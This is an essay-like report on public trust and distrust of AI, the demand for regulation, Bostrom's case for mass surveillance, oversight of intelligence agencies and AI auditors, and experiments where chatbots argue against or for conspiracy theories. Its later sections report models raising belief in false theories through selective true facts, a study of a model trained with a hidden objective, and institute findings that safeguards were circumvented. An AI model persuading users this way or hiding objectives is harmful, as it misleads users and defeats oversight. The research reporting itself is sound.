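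By September 2026, 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Politicians did little better in the AP-NORC poll reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), where 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. When asked which party would do a better job, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither.

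A poll that doesn't offer "neither" as an answer can make it look as if nearly every voter trusts one of the parties on AI. When Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters in April which party would better handle AI, 51% named the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, but some of them probably picked the party they distrusted less.

Many people who are distrustful about AI must also support oversight of it. At most 14% of Quinnipiac's respondents did not support independent safety standards. Even if all of them were among the 74% who distrusted company leaders, 60% of the sample would both distrust the leaders and support the standards. So at least four in five of those who distrusted the leaders supported the standards. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. By the same reasoning, about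 half or more of those who trusted neither party on AI held this view.

That calculation can't show that distrust makes people want rules, because trusting people may want them just as much. It also doesn't measure conspiracy beliefs. The word "independent" in Quinnipiac's question let respondents imagine whichever standard-setter they liked, perhaps a university or a consumer group. Support might fall if the question named an existing agency.

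Democrats were less likely than Republicans to trust the government with technology but more likely to want it to regulate AI, which fits the idea that distrust of government goes with support for regulation. However, Democrats tend to favour regulation of business in general, and with a Republican in the White House they had an extra reason to agree that the government had done too little. A pollster could separate these explanations by asking the same questions under a Democratic president.

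### Why distrust can increase the demand for rules

The economists Philippe Aghion, Yann Algan, Pierre Cahuc and Andrei Shleifer found in *Regulation and Distrust* (2010) that countries where people trust each other less have more regulation. They claim that people in these countries want more regulation even though they know their officials are corrupt.

Their model begins in the family, where people decide whether to invest in becoming civic. Civic people do no harm to others when they go into business, while uncivic people may pollute a river or sell bad goods. The community then votes on whether to regulate business. Regulation prevents some of this harm, but uncivic officials demand bribes. People who expect most of their neighbours to be uncivic still vote for regulation, because they fear the bribes less than uncontrolled business.

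A simplified version, with symbols that are not theirs, shows the step that matters for AI. Regulation is worth having when:

d × h × s > c

Here d is the share of firms that would do harm without regulation, h is the harm each of them would do, s is the fraction of that harm which regulation prevents, and c is the cost of regulation per firm, including bribes. Suppose h is 100, s is one half and c is 20. If one firm in ten is harmful, regulation prevents harm worth 5 per firm at a cost of 20, and people should reject it. If six in ten are harmful, it prevents harm worth 30 per firm at the same cost. So a voter who becomes more suspicious of firms has a good reason to want even a rather bad regulator.

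In the model, heavy regulation and corruption also reduce the reward for being civic, so fewer people bother, and distrust persists. A society can therefore settle into a stable state with either high trust and few rules or low trust and many rules. Aghion and colleagues supported the model with individual survey answers, comparisons between countries, and changes in opinion as countries left socialism. None of this evidence was experimental, and bad government might cause both the distrust and the excessive rules.

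Hans Pitlik and Ludek Kouba questioned how general the pattern is in *Does social distrust always lead to a stronger support for government intervention?* (2015). Using more extensive survey data, they found, according to Zhang and Dafoe's summary, that people prefer government regulation if they trust the government more than they trust major companies. In the formula, distrust of companies raises d, the share of firms that people expect to do harm, while distrust of officials lowers s, the fraction of the harm they expect regulation to prevent. If s falls from one half to one tenth, regulation still costs 20 but prevents harm worth at most 10, even if every firm is harmful.

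Someone with an ordinary distrust of officials, who thinks they are lazy or take bribes, may still expect them to stop some harm. But in many AI conspiracy theories the government and the companies are partners, so a believer would expect a regulator to help cause the harm. That makes s zero or negative, and the believer would not think the regulator worth having, however much they suspected the companies. A believer might still support "independent" rules in a poll while opposing every body that the government could plausibly set up.

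In 2018, Americans trusted technology companies more than the federal government and overwhelmingly wanted AI to be carefully managed. These results are compatible with Pitlik and Kouba's finding, because Zhang and Dafoe did not specify in their question that the government would do the managing, and a person who trusts companies could want them to manage AI themselves. National totals also cannot test the finding, which concerns differences between individuals.

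Applying either study to AI requires a further inference. The main measure in *Regulation and Distrust* is whether people think others in general can be trusted. The model doesn't predict what oversight someone would want if they trust their neighbours and suspect only the intelligence agencies and the people who run AI companies.

### Why suspicion can make people withdraw

In *The social consequences of conspiracism* (2014), the psychologists Daniel Jolley and Karen Douglas tested whether reading conspiracy theories affects people's political intentions. In the first of two experiments, some participants read material supporting theories that the government had been involved in events such as the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, while others read material refuting such theories. Those who read the supporting material were less inclined to engage in politics, for instance by voting, and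 a feeling of political powerlessness statistically accounted for the difference.

People who believe a hidden group decides everything will naturally feel that voting changes nothing. Those who want rules for AI would then do little to get them. They would still count towards the 86% in a poll, but might not answer a public consultation, write to a senator or vote for a candidate who favours AI safeguards.

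The experiment provides weaker evidence than this account suggests. It had no group that read nothing about conspiracies, so the refutations could have caused part of the difference by making people feel more able to influence politics. With fewer than 200 participants, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 of a standard deviation or more. Published effects from small studies also tend to shrink when researchers repeat the studies. The second experiment included a control group and used theories that climate change is a hoax. People who read those theories were less willing to reduce their carbon footprint than either the control group or people who read refutations. But someone persuaded that climate change is a hoax has an obvious reason not to cut emissions, so this result is weaker evidence of withdrawal from politics, although Jolley and Douglas found that the climate theories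 also influenced political intentions.

Theories about AI could instead raise turnout, at least for a while. According to The Yeshiva World, nearly two-thirds of registered voters in the CNN poll said AI and data centres would be extremely or very important to their vote for Congress. Voters often say that about whatever is in the news, and the figure does not show how many of them suspected a plot. Still, it gives no sign that fear of AI in general had made people feel voting was useless.

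Some researchers think suspicion changes the kind of action people take more than the amount. Roland Imhoff, Lea Dieterle and Pia Lamberty (2021) asked people in Germany and the United States to imagine a society that powerful groups secretly controlled, and to say what they would do in it. Compared with people who imagined other conditions, they were less drawn to lawful political activity and more drawn to illegal activity, including violence. But imagining such a society is different from believing you live in one, and most people would accept more drastic measures against a secret dictatorship if they were sure they lived under it.

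### Conspiracy beliefs and violence

The campaign against 5G mobile networks is the clearest recent precedent for violence against a technology. In the spring of 2020, people in Britain set fire to dozens of phone masts and abused telecoms engineers after a theory spread linking 5G to COVID-19. Jolley and Jenny Paterson then surveyed 601 Britons for *Pylons ablaze* (2020). People who believed the 5G theories more strongly were angrier, and angrier people were more willing to justify the attacks and to consider doing something similar. These links were strongest among the most paranoid. A general tendency to believe in conspiracies was linked to approval of violence in much the same way.

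Jolley and Paterson measured belief, anger and approval at one time, so they could not establish which came first. An angry person who already likes the idea of burning a mast may adopt a theory to justify it. Their survey also measured what people would justify or consider, and very few people who call an arson attack justified will ever commit one.

Court records can show why a particular attacker acted. In 2021 an American, Seth Pendley, pleaded guilty to attempting to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia, and a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison. The FBI caught him by having an undercover employee give him fake explosives. According to the Justice Department, Pendley believed the centre served the FBI, the CIA and other federal agencies. He hoped the attack would provoke the "oligarchy" he thought ran the country into a reaction that would turn Americans against it.

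Pendley was right that Amazon sells computing services to the CIA, under contracts that newspapers had reported years earlier. His claim about an oligarchy went beyond this. The case is therefore close to what this history gives reason to fear, which is that someone will treat real cooperation between a company and an intelligence agency as a reason to use explosives. But it is a single case, it preceded the present dispute, and AI was not Pendley's motive.

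An attack on an AI company would not by itself show that the attacker believed in a conspiracy. The attacker might expect AI to kill everyone without thinking that anyone is hiding anything, or might simply have lost a job. Only the attacker's own words, in messages or in court, could show which motive it was.

### Accepting a particular decision

Almost none of these polls asked about the third kind of support. The closest is Quinnipiac University Poll's earlier survey of the same title, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which polled 1,397 adults on 19–23 March. In it, 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, but people were divided when asked about a specific use. The military's use of AI in surveillance for security purposes was supported by 45% and opposed by 44%. Among Gen Z, the youngest adults, 58% were opposed, while 53% of baby boomers were in favour.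 A court or inspector who approved such a programme would therefore disappoint a large part of the public, whatever the reasoning.

The same respondents opposed an AI data centre in their own community by 65% to 24%. Of the opponents, 72% cited electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. Quinnipiac listed only those three reasons, so the poll doesn't show how many opponents were also worried about surveillance. The listed reasons would be enough to explain the opposition, so a planning official should not assume that people who object to a data centre believe in a conspiracy.

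Research on genetically modified food gives a better idea of how suspicion affects public acceptance of a regulator's decisions. In the studies that Zhang and Dafoe review, people who trusted scientists and regulators were more willing to accept such food, and people who distrusted the food industry were more likely to oppose it. Scientists had agreed that it was safe to eat, yet only 19% of Americans thought scientists understood its health effects very well. Many also thought scientists cared more about their industry than about the public. Expert approval did little to reassure people who doubted the experts' motives. These are correlations too, and someone who dislikes the food for another reason may come to distrust whoever approves it.

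As with genetically modified food, most people cannot check safety claims about AI for themselves. Suspicion of a federal AI regulator has a firmer basis, however, because American agencies have a documented record of hiding what they do with technology. General confidence in the government is also low. Fortune (2026) reports that mistrust of what the federal government says has risen since 2019 on nearly every topic in an AP-NORC survey, including from 37% to 53% on education.

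Suspicion probably does the least damage to support for AI rules in general. In one country where three-quarters of people distrusted the leaders of AI companies, 86% supported rules, and suspicion of the companies may even be one reason for that support. Trust in a specific oversight body is more vulnerable, especially if the body belongs to the government or depends on the industry that people suspect. Acceptance of individual decisions is probably the most vulnerable, because a person who thinks the regulator is part of a plot has a reason to reject every ruling. This last judgement rests on indirect evidence about genetically modified food and on reasoning about how someone with that belief would act.

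Pollsters could easily test whether suspicion mainly harms acceptance of an agency's decisions. They could tell half of a sample that a named agency had allowed a company to release a powerful model, and the other half that the agency had blocked the release. Everyone would then say whether the decision should stand, even if they disagreed with it. People who want strict rules may welcome a ban even from an agency they despise, so the most important answers would come from people who disliked the decision they read about. If suspicion mainly harms acceptance, suspicious people in that group should be much more likely than the others to want the decision overturned, even if they had supported safety rules just as strongly at the start of the interview.

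## Oversight that itself needs monitoring or secrecy

To check a model or a data centre, an AI oversight body has to learn things that companies, and sometimes ordinary users, would rather keep private. It then has to keep much of what it learns secret. People who suspect that AI safety is a cover for surveillance are therefore right that oversight involves some surveillance, though how much depends on the measure.

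### What safety measures would observe

Reports on large training runs, in which developers build models by processing vast amounts of data, contain the least information about the public. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required companies to tell the Commerce Department about any run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and to share their safety-test results and precautions against theft. An H100, the standard AI chip of that year, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so about 32,000 of them would take three months to reach the threshold. The reports contained business secrets but nothing about the people who used the finished model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In the European Union, the guide *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can demand information from developers, examine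 their models or order a recall.

Developers can also rent computing power, so the same order called for identity checks on the customers of cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring providers to collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, and to report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The providers would keep the records and the government would see only the reports, much as banks report suspected money laundering. But a provider can't tell who is foreign without asking everyone, so the checks would have reached Americans who had nothing to do with AI.

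The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and location checks on the chips are a way to catch smugglers. In the simplest design, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns it signed with a secret key. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the number was sent, the round trip was at most 2,000 km, so the chip must be within 1,000 km of the server. Whoever runs the server, perhaps the manufacturer, learns roughly where the chip is but not what it is calculating. Some people have still concluded that the checks reveal more. In July 2025, after American legislators had proposed such checks, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its chips, and Nvidia replied that there were none.

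Company review of conversations is much more intrusive. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it looks for ChatGPT users who seem to be planning to harm others, that human reviewers read their conversations, and that the reviewers may refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. A court can also order OpenAI to hand over the conversations it holds. Finding such users means scanning the conversations of people nobody suspects, so this is a form of mass surveillance, though a private company runs it and has announced it.

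Public pressure has favoured more monitoring. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had banned the suspect's account the previous June. It had considered telling the police but decided the case did not meet its threshold. Canadian ministers demanded an explanation, and the company changed its criteria. Users who say that OpenAI reports some people to the police are right, but the claim that the police read every conversation goes beyond this evidence.

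### Bostrom's argument for watching everyone

The best-known argument for going much further comes from a philosopher who helped to found the study of AI risk. Nick Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. His argument runs roughly as follows:

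1. If technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely under present conditions.
2. Under present conditions, some people would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves, and states cannot reliably stop them.
3. Banning research, changing people's motives and restricting materials would not protect against every such technology.
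4. General protection would require states to watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone preparing an attack.
5. A system that could do this would take years to build, so it might have to exist before the danger appears.

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population, or more than halving world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether such a technology exists, but thinks nobody should be confident that it doesn't. Sceptics can answer that the most destructive technologies have so far needed rare materials or scarce skills, and that protective technologies such as vaccines have improved too. These are reasons to lower the probability, but not to treat it as zero.

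Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon, or over 8,000 people worldwide. Critics think he exaggerates the danger. Most terrorists have a cause that would perish with everybody else, and those who want destruction for its own sake may lack the patience to carry out a plan. But if the weapon were as easy to make as the one in his example, a few hundred determined people would be enough.

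Bostrom estimates that changing people's motives enough to halve the number of would-be destroyers would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%. Nobody knows whether devastation would take one such person or 100,000, a range of five factors of ten. Halving the total helps only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. That gap covers log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, of a factor of ten, so if each factor of ten is equally likely, the risk falls by 0.3/5, or 6%.

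The same reasoning does not count against measures aimed at one technology. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored firms could supply synthetic DNA, so that nobody else would need DNA synthesis machines. If an engineered disease is the most likely black ball, this would remove much of the danger without watching the public. Bostrom replies that such measures cover only special cases and may work only for a time.

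Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what general protection could involve. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and people monitor the officers. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, which is less than 1% of world output.

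Bostrom doesn't say how many officers the system would need. Spending an average of five minutes a month on each of eight billion people would take about four million full-time officers. By his estimate, about four of them would be willing to destroy civilisation, and many more might misuse what they saw for money or out of jealousy. A government that took control of the system could also make opposition impossible and stay in power indefinitely. Bostrom acknowledges the danger of despotism but leaves it to others to weigh the overall benefits and drawbacks.

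The last premise is that a threat could emerge quickly. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain how to kill millions with it the next. Bostrom considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it is risky even if nobody intends to turn the key. He quotes Julian Sanchez, who warned in 2013 that such a system would be hard to dismantle and too powerful in the wrong hands. Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in a panic. COINTELPRO is a reason to doubt this, because the FBI used ordinary powers against lawful critics for 15 years without any comparable emergency.

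Even if every premise holds, Bostrom's argument supports watching the public only for dangers that individuals or small groups can cause. He mentions a different kind of danger in the race to build superintelligent AI, where competing developers have a reason to launch a system before it is safe. He doubts that domestic surveillance would help with dangers that come from rivalry between powerful actors, and thinks it might make things worse. This favours inspecting AI developers over watching the public. His case for watching individuals would apply to AI only if anyone could download a model that could help a lone attacker kill millions.

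*Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*, an article that circulated on a mailing list in 2019, called the paper's ideas "a chilling set of proposals, particularly in a post-Snowden world". Bostrom used the freedom tag to illustrate what might be necessary if an unproven hypothesis were true. But he did conclude that the hypothesis gives a reason to strengthen surveillance, so people who share Dragu's worry that AI warnings are an excuse for global control can cite him accurately. The paper, which he published openly in an academic journal, does not support the further claim that AI researchers are secretly planning to tag the population.

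### Inspecting data centres without reading the data

Most proposals for AI governance concern companies that can afford tens of thousands of chips. Inspectors can count chips, measure electricity use and examine a training run without needing any data about the public except what is in the training data.

That boundary could move. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match the 32,000-chip model after five years with about 180 chips. To keep track of every model above a fixed level of danger, a government would have to monitor universities and small firms, and eventually individuals. It could keep raising its threshold instead if it cared only about the most advanced models. Citizens can reasonably ask which of these aims a law has, and whether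 it bars inspectors from collecting users' data.

Researchers have also proposed ways to check a company's claims without copying its secrets. In a 2023 scheme by Yonadav Shavit, chips regularly record a digital fingerprint of the model during training. The fingerprint is a short number that almost certainly changes if the model changes, but nobody can reconstruct the model from it. The company later gives an inspector its account of the training run. The inspector picks stretches of the run at random, repeats the calculations in a secure facility, and checks that the results match the fingerprints. If the company falsified a fraction f of the stretches and the inspector checks n of them, the chance of missing the fraud is (1 − f)ⁿ. With 5% falsified and 60 checked, that is 0.95⁶⁰, or under 5%.

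For data about people, Bostrom mentions "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must consent before anyone can use a system, and each official sees only what a particular decision requires. For example, a company could encrypt a flagged conversation and split the key between itself, a court and a privacy regulator, so that none of them could read it alone. This would protect users from a rogue employee, but much less from a government that controls both the court and the regulator.

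Cryptographic methods reduce how much private information an inspector needs, but people still have to decide whether to trust the inspector. They also cannot detect an undeclared data centre. Most citizens cannot check the mathematics, so they would have to trust cryptographers, and the NSA has secretly weakened a cryptographic standard before.

### Courts and watchdogs that supervise intelligence agencies

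*The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) argues that people cannot assess every AI system they encounter, so their trust depends on whether the rules around AI appear to work. People need to see that rule-breakers are punished and that something other than goodwill restrains those in power. An oversight body that works in secret struggles to show either. Outsiders can still ask who appoints its members, what those members can see, whether they can disagree in public, whether the body publishes the errors it finds, and whether it can stop a programme.

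| Test | US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board since 2025 | UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The Chief Justice chooses 11 serving federal judges for terms of up to seven years. | The president nominates five members and the Senate confirms them. President Trump dismissed three in January 2025, leaving one. | The prime minister appoints a current or former senior judge for three years, on the recommendation of senior judges and a minister. |
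| Access | The court sees what the government submits, can ask for more, and can invite outside lawyers to comment. | The law entitles the Board to agencies' records and to interviews with their staff. | Agencies must give the commissioner's inspectors whatever they need. |
| Dissent | One judge usually decides alone. | Members can publish separate opinions, but a lone member has no colleagues to disagree with. | One judicial commissioner decides on each warrant, without published dissents. |
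| Publication of errors | Agencies report errors to the court. The government must consider releasing important opinions. | The Board publishes reports without their classified parts. | An annual report gives figures and examples. The prime minister can remove passages. |
| Power to stop a programme | The court can refuse or restrict surveillance. | None. The Board makes recommendations. | Commissioners can refuse warrants. |

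The American court has restrained the NSA more than its reputation suggests. Between 1979 and 2012 it rejected 11 of about 34,000 applications, which led critics to call it a rubber stamp, although that figure leaves out applications the government changed or withdrew after objections. In early 2009 Judge Reggie Walton learned that the NSA had been checking new phone records every day against a list of nearly 18,000 numbers, most of which did not meet the required standard of suspicion. For about six months, he barred the agency from searching the records unless the court gave approval case by case. The public did not learn of this until September 2013. Publishing the order at the time would have revealed the programme, so the restriction gave outsiders no reason to trust the court or the agency.

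The Oversight Board could once cite its own record as evidence of independence. In 2014 the members who called the phone-records programme unlawful were appointees of President Obama, whose administration was running it. The dismissals in January 2025 showed that a president can remove members who might reach such a conclusion. Judge Walton ruled in May 2025 that the removal of two of the dismissed members was illegal, but an appeals court suspended his ruling. Readers of the staff's 2026 report on Section 702 therefore had no opinion from the other party's members to compare it with, unlike readers in 2014 and 2023.

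Britain's oversight body, the strongest of the three, has both access and the power to refuse. A minister's warrant for phone tapping normally takes effect only after a judicial commissioner approves it. The commissioner's reports have described police searching innocent people's homes after errors in tracing an internet address. The body's most damaging finding came in 2019, when the first commissioner, Adrian Fulford, found that MI5 had handled some of the data it collected in an "undoubtedly unlawful" way. Most of the detail became public through a lawsuit by the campaign group Liberty, not through his annual report.

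### AI testing bodies and the White House accord

The equivalent bodies for AI have less power. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which replaced the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the Commerce Department. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's science and technology department. The third column below covers the auditors promised under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026.

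| Test | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The Commerce Department chooses the director. | The government chooses the leadership. | Each company hires its own auditor. |
| Access | Companies agree to provide it. | Companies agree to provide it. | The company and the auditor negotiate it. |
| Dissent | Staff have no formal right to publish one. | Staff have no formal right to publish one. | The accord does not provide for it. |
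| Publication of errors | It publishes some evaluations. | It publishes some evaluations. | Auditors report to a committee of the company's board. |
| Power to stop a model | None of its own. | None. | None. |

CAISI tests models before release under agreements from the Biden administration that officials have since renegotiated, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In 2025 it published an unflattering evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. That evaluation may be accurate, but it also suited a department that promotes American technology, so it is weak evidence that CAISI would publish something equally damaging about an American company.

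Other parts of the government can stop a model. In June 2026 officials used export controls to effectively take two Anthropic models off the market until the company had strengthened their security, according to Fortune (2026). By August the White House had a framework for testing models before release, but would not publish it. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a testing window of up to 30 days, promises of confidentiality and a classified threshold. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research institute, called the secrecy "baffling". Nolan (2026) reports critics' fear that officials may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start. There may be a good security reason to hide a threshold that describes how to build a weapon, but it is harder to see why a company's rivals shouldn't know the procedure it has to follow.

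Excessive secrecy can also provoke disclosures. Bostrom recalls that the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s. The article's writer objected to letting a few experts declare subjects off-limits, because he thought this protected the nuclear establishment from challenge.

The British institute has reported finding ways around the safeguards of every AI system it has tested. This finding is more persuasive than criticism of a foreign rival because the institute relies on the companies it is criticising for access, and the British government has signed agreements with several of them to attract investment. But the institute chooses what to publish, and outsiders cannot tell how many results it has withheld.

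The accord leaves even more to the companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight. Developers monitor their models during training and use, an internal team checks that monitoring, an outside auditor assesses whether it works, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal duties. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, with no deadline for finishing an audit. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that companies can define the scope of their own oversight. Most of the people who told Quinnipiac they wanted independent safety standards probably did not have this arrangement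 in mind.

The government task force that agreed the deadlines with the companies is awkwardly placed to reassure people who fear surveillance. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, is the Director of National Intelligence, the post James Clapper held when he gave the Senate his false answer. Clayton's role has an ordinary explanation, since AI affects national security, and the accord doesn't give the task force any data about the public.

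Some auditors also want stricter rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would keep careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both writers work for companies that sell audits and could gain from rules that exclude cheaper competitors. The problem they describe is still real, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace a strict one. O'Brien and Miller noticed a similar gap in the voluntary commitments that the Biden White House announced in 2023, which called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology.

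OpenAI's first agreements with outside assessors show how much depends on the terms. On 16 November it named four, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's conditions. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

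These terms are better than unexplained redactions because readers will at least learn where the gaps are and how they affect the conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. METR worked under a similar constraint earlier in the year, when the companies approved which of their non-public information it could disclose in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

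### Why a finding against the sponsor persuades

A serious finding by an oversight body against its sponsor (whoever appoints, funds or hires it) is stronger evidence about the body's independence than a reassuring report, because a body under its sponsor's control can always issue assurances. As an invented example, suppose a citizen thinks a body is equally likely to be independent or controlled. She expects an independent body to publish a serious finding against its sponsor in 30% of years, and a controlled one in 3%. Such a finding has a likelihood ratio of 10, so it raises her estimate that the body is independent from 50% to 91%. A year with only reassuring reports has a ratio of 0.70/0.97, or 0.72, so it lowers her estimate from 50% to 42%.

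She might suspect that a controlled body would publish a few minor faults to look independent. If she thinks it would do this in 20% of years, criticism has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 and raises her estimate that the body is independent to 60%. The most persuasive findings are therefore those that damage the sponsor. The Oversight Board met this standard in its 2014 report by telling a president that his own programme was illegal.

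This is unfair to a body whose sponsor is behaving well, since the body has nothing damaging to report. One remedy is to plant faults and publish how many the auditors find. Anthropic's researchers tried something similar in 2025, when they trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth could talk to the model but could not examine its internal workings or training data, which suggests how much an auditor's access matters.

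An oversight body that must keep a report secret could publish the report's digital fingerprint immediately and the full text years later. Readers could then confirm that nobody had rewritten it in the meantime. If Judge Walton's court had done this in 2009, the orders released in 2013 would have come with proof that he had acted before the leak. But a fingerprint would not show whether the original report was honest or complete.

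Some critics will reject adverse findings too. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism. Those ties are a fair reason to want evaluators from other backgrounds as well. But a critic who sees every harsh report as propaganda for regulation and every mild one as a favour to the companies cannot use either as evidence.

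An oversight body can ask such a critic in advance which evaluator he would believe and what result would change his mind. If he names someone competent, that person could repeat part of the work under the same confidentiality rules, perhaps on tests the critic chooses. If he would believe nobody, no form of oversight will persuade him, but the body should still answer his specific objections, because a person who wrongly suspects a plot may have noticed a real error.

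## Communicating AI risk to people who suspect a plot

Before 2024, psychologists had little success in talking people out of conspiracy theories, and many thought these beliefs met emotional needs that facts could not meet. Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), suspected that the facts people were given had been too general. Two people who think the Moon landings were fake may have different reasons, and a leaflet that answers one of them won't persuade the other. An AI model can respond to the reasons each person gives.

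### Chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories

The researchers recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it, then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. About 60% then discussed the theory with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to argue against it. The conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes. The others talked to the model about something neutral, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

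Arguing with the model lowered people's confidence by 16.8 points more than a neutral conversation in the first study, and by 12.3 points more in the second. Belief fell by about 20% in each study. Confidence had not recovered when participants in the first study answered again ten days and two months later. This effect is unusually large and lasting, but only 27% of those who argued with the model in the first study ended with confidence below 50. Nearly three-quarters still thought their theory was at least as likely to be true as false.

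The model seems to persuade mainly by supplying relevant facts. *Just the facts*, a follow-up with 1,297 participants, tested eight versions of the conversation and found the effect in most of them. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, then tested what happens when few facts are known. They ran one experiment with 472 participants within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and another with 1,042 after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. In both, talking to the model lowered belief by about 7 points compared with an unrelated conversation, and by about 6 compared with reading a list of the known facts.

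After the attempt on Trump, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman, the model offered less evidence and more often advised people to wait for it. This lowered belief in a plot but did not raise trust in the official explanation. A chatbot might help in the same way with the cryptography findings of December 2026, by telling a worried user which questions nobody outside can yet answer. It is less clear whether the benefit carries over to the next event. Two months later, participants who had argued with the model about the first attempt were less likely to think the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers found no such effect on beliefs about a later mass shooting.

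About 1.2% of participants in the 2024 experiments, some 26 people, named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret experiments in mind control. Costello, Pennycook and Rand estimated that arguing with the model raised belief in these by 6.5 points, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52, so the estimate is almost uninformative. They also compared the effects on true and false theories directly and found a difference of about 21 points, with a margin of 8 to 33. That suggests the model was not talking people out of theories regardless of whether they were true. But this comparison is oddly more precise than the estimate for the true theories alone, and with so few people neither figure deserves much weight.

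MK Ultra is also an easy case, because the documents have been public for decades and the model had learned about them. A conspiracy that is still secret would be much harder. In May 2013, the public record available for training a chatbot contained official denials and the claims of a few whistleblowers who had little documentation. A chatbot trained on that record might well have talked someone out of the correct belief that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records.

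### Chatbots that argue for conspiracy theories

AI can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. With an ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it. Removing the model's safeguards made little difference to either figure. Fact-checking showed that about nine in ten of the theories were false.

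The researchers later tested four of the leading models of early 2026. When instructed to promote the theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. So a company can build a model that resists such instructions, but the other three companies had not.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information cut the rise in belief by roughly two-thirds, to 4.6 points, and barely reduced its ability to argue against the theories. Some of the remaining rise came from true statements. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the models raised belief by 5 to 12 points, depending on the study, because they selected facts that supported the theories and left out the rest.

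Theories about AI and surveillance are especially open to this because there are so many true facts to pick from. A chatbot could describe the telegrams of Operation SHAMROCK, the NSA's phone records and ICE's face-recognition app so accurately that a fact-checker would find nothing to correct, and still leave the user believing that one secret plan connects them.

The damage was reversible, at least immediately afterward. After the misleading conversations, the researchers told participants about the deception and had a model rebut the false claims. Belief then dropped below where it had started. Outside an experiment, a user may never learn that a chatbot misled them.

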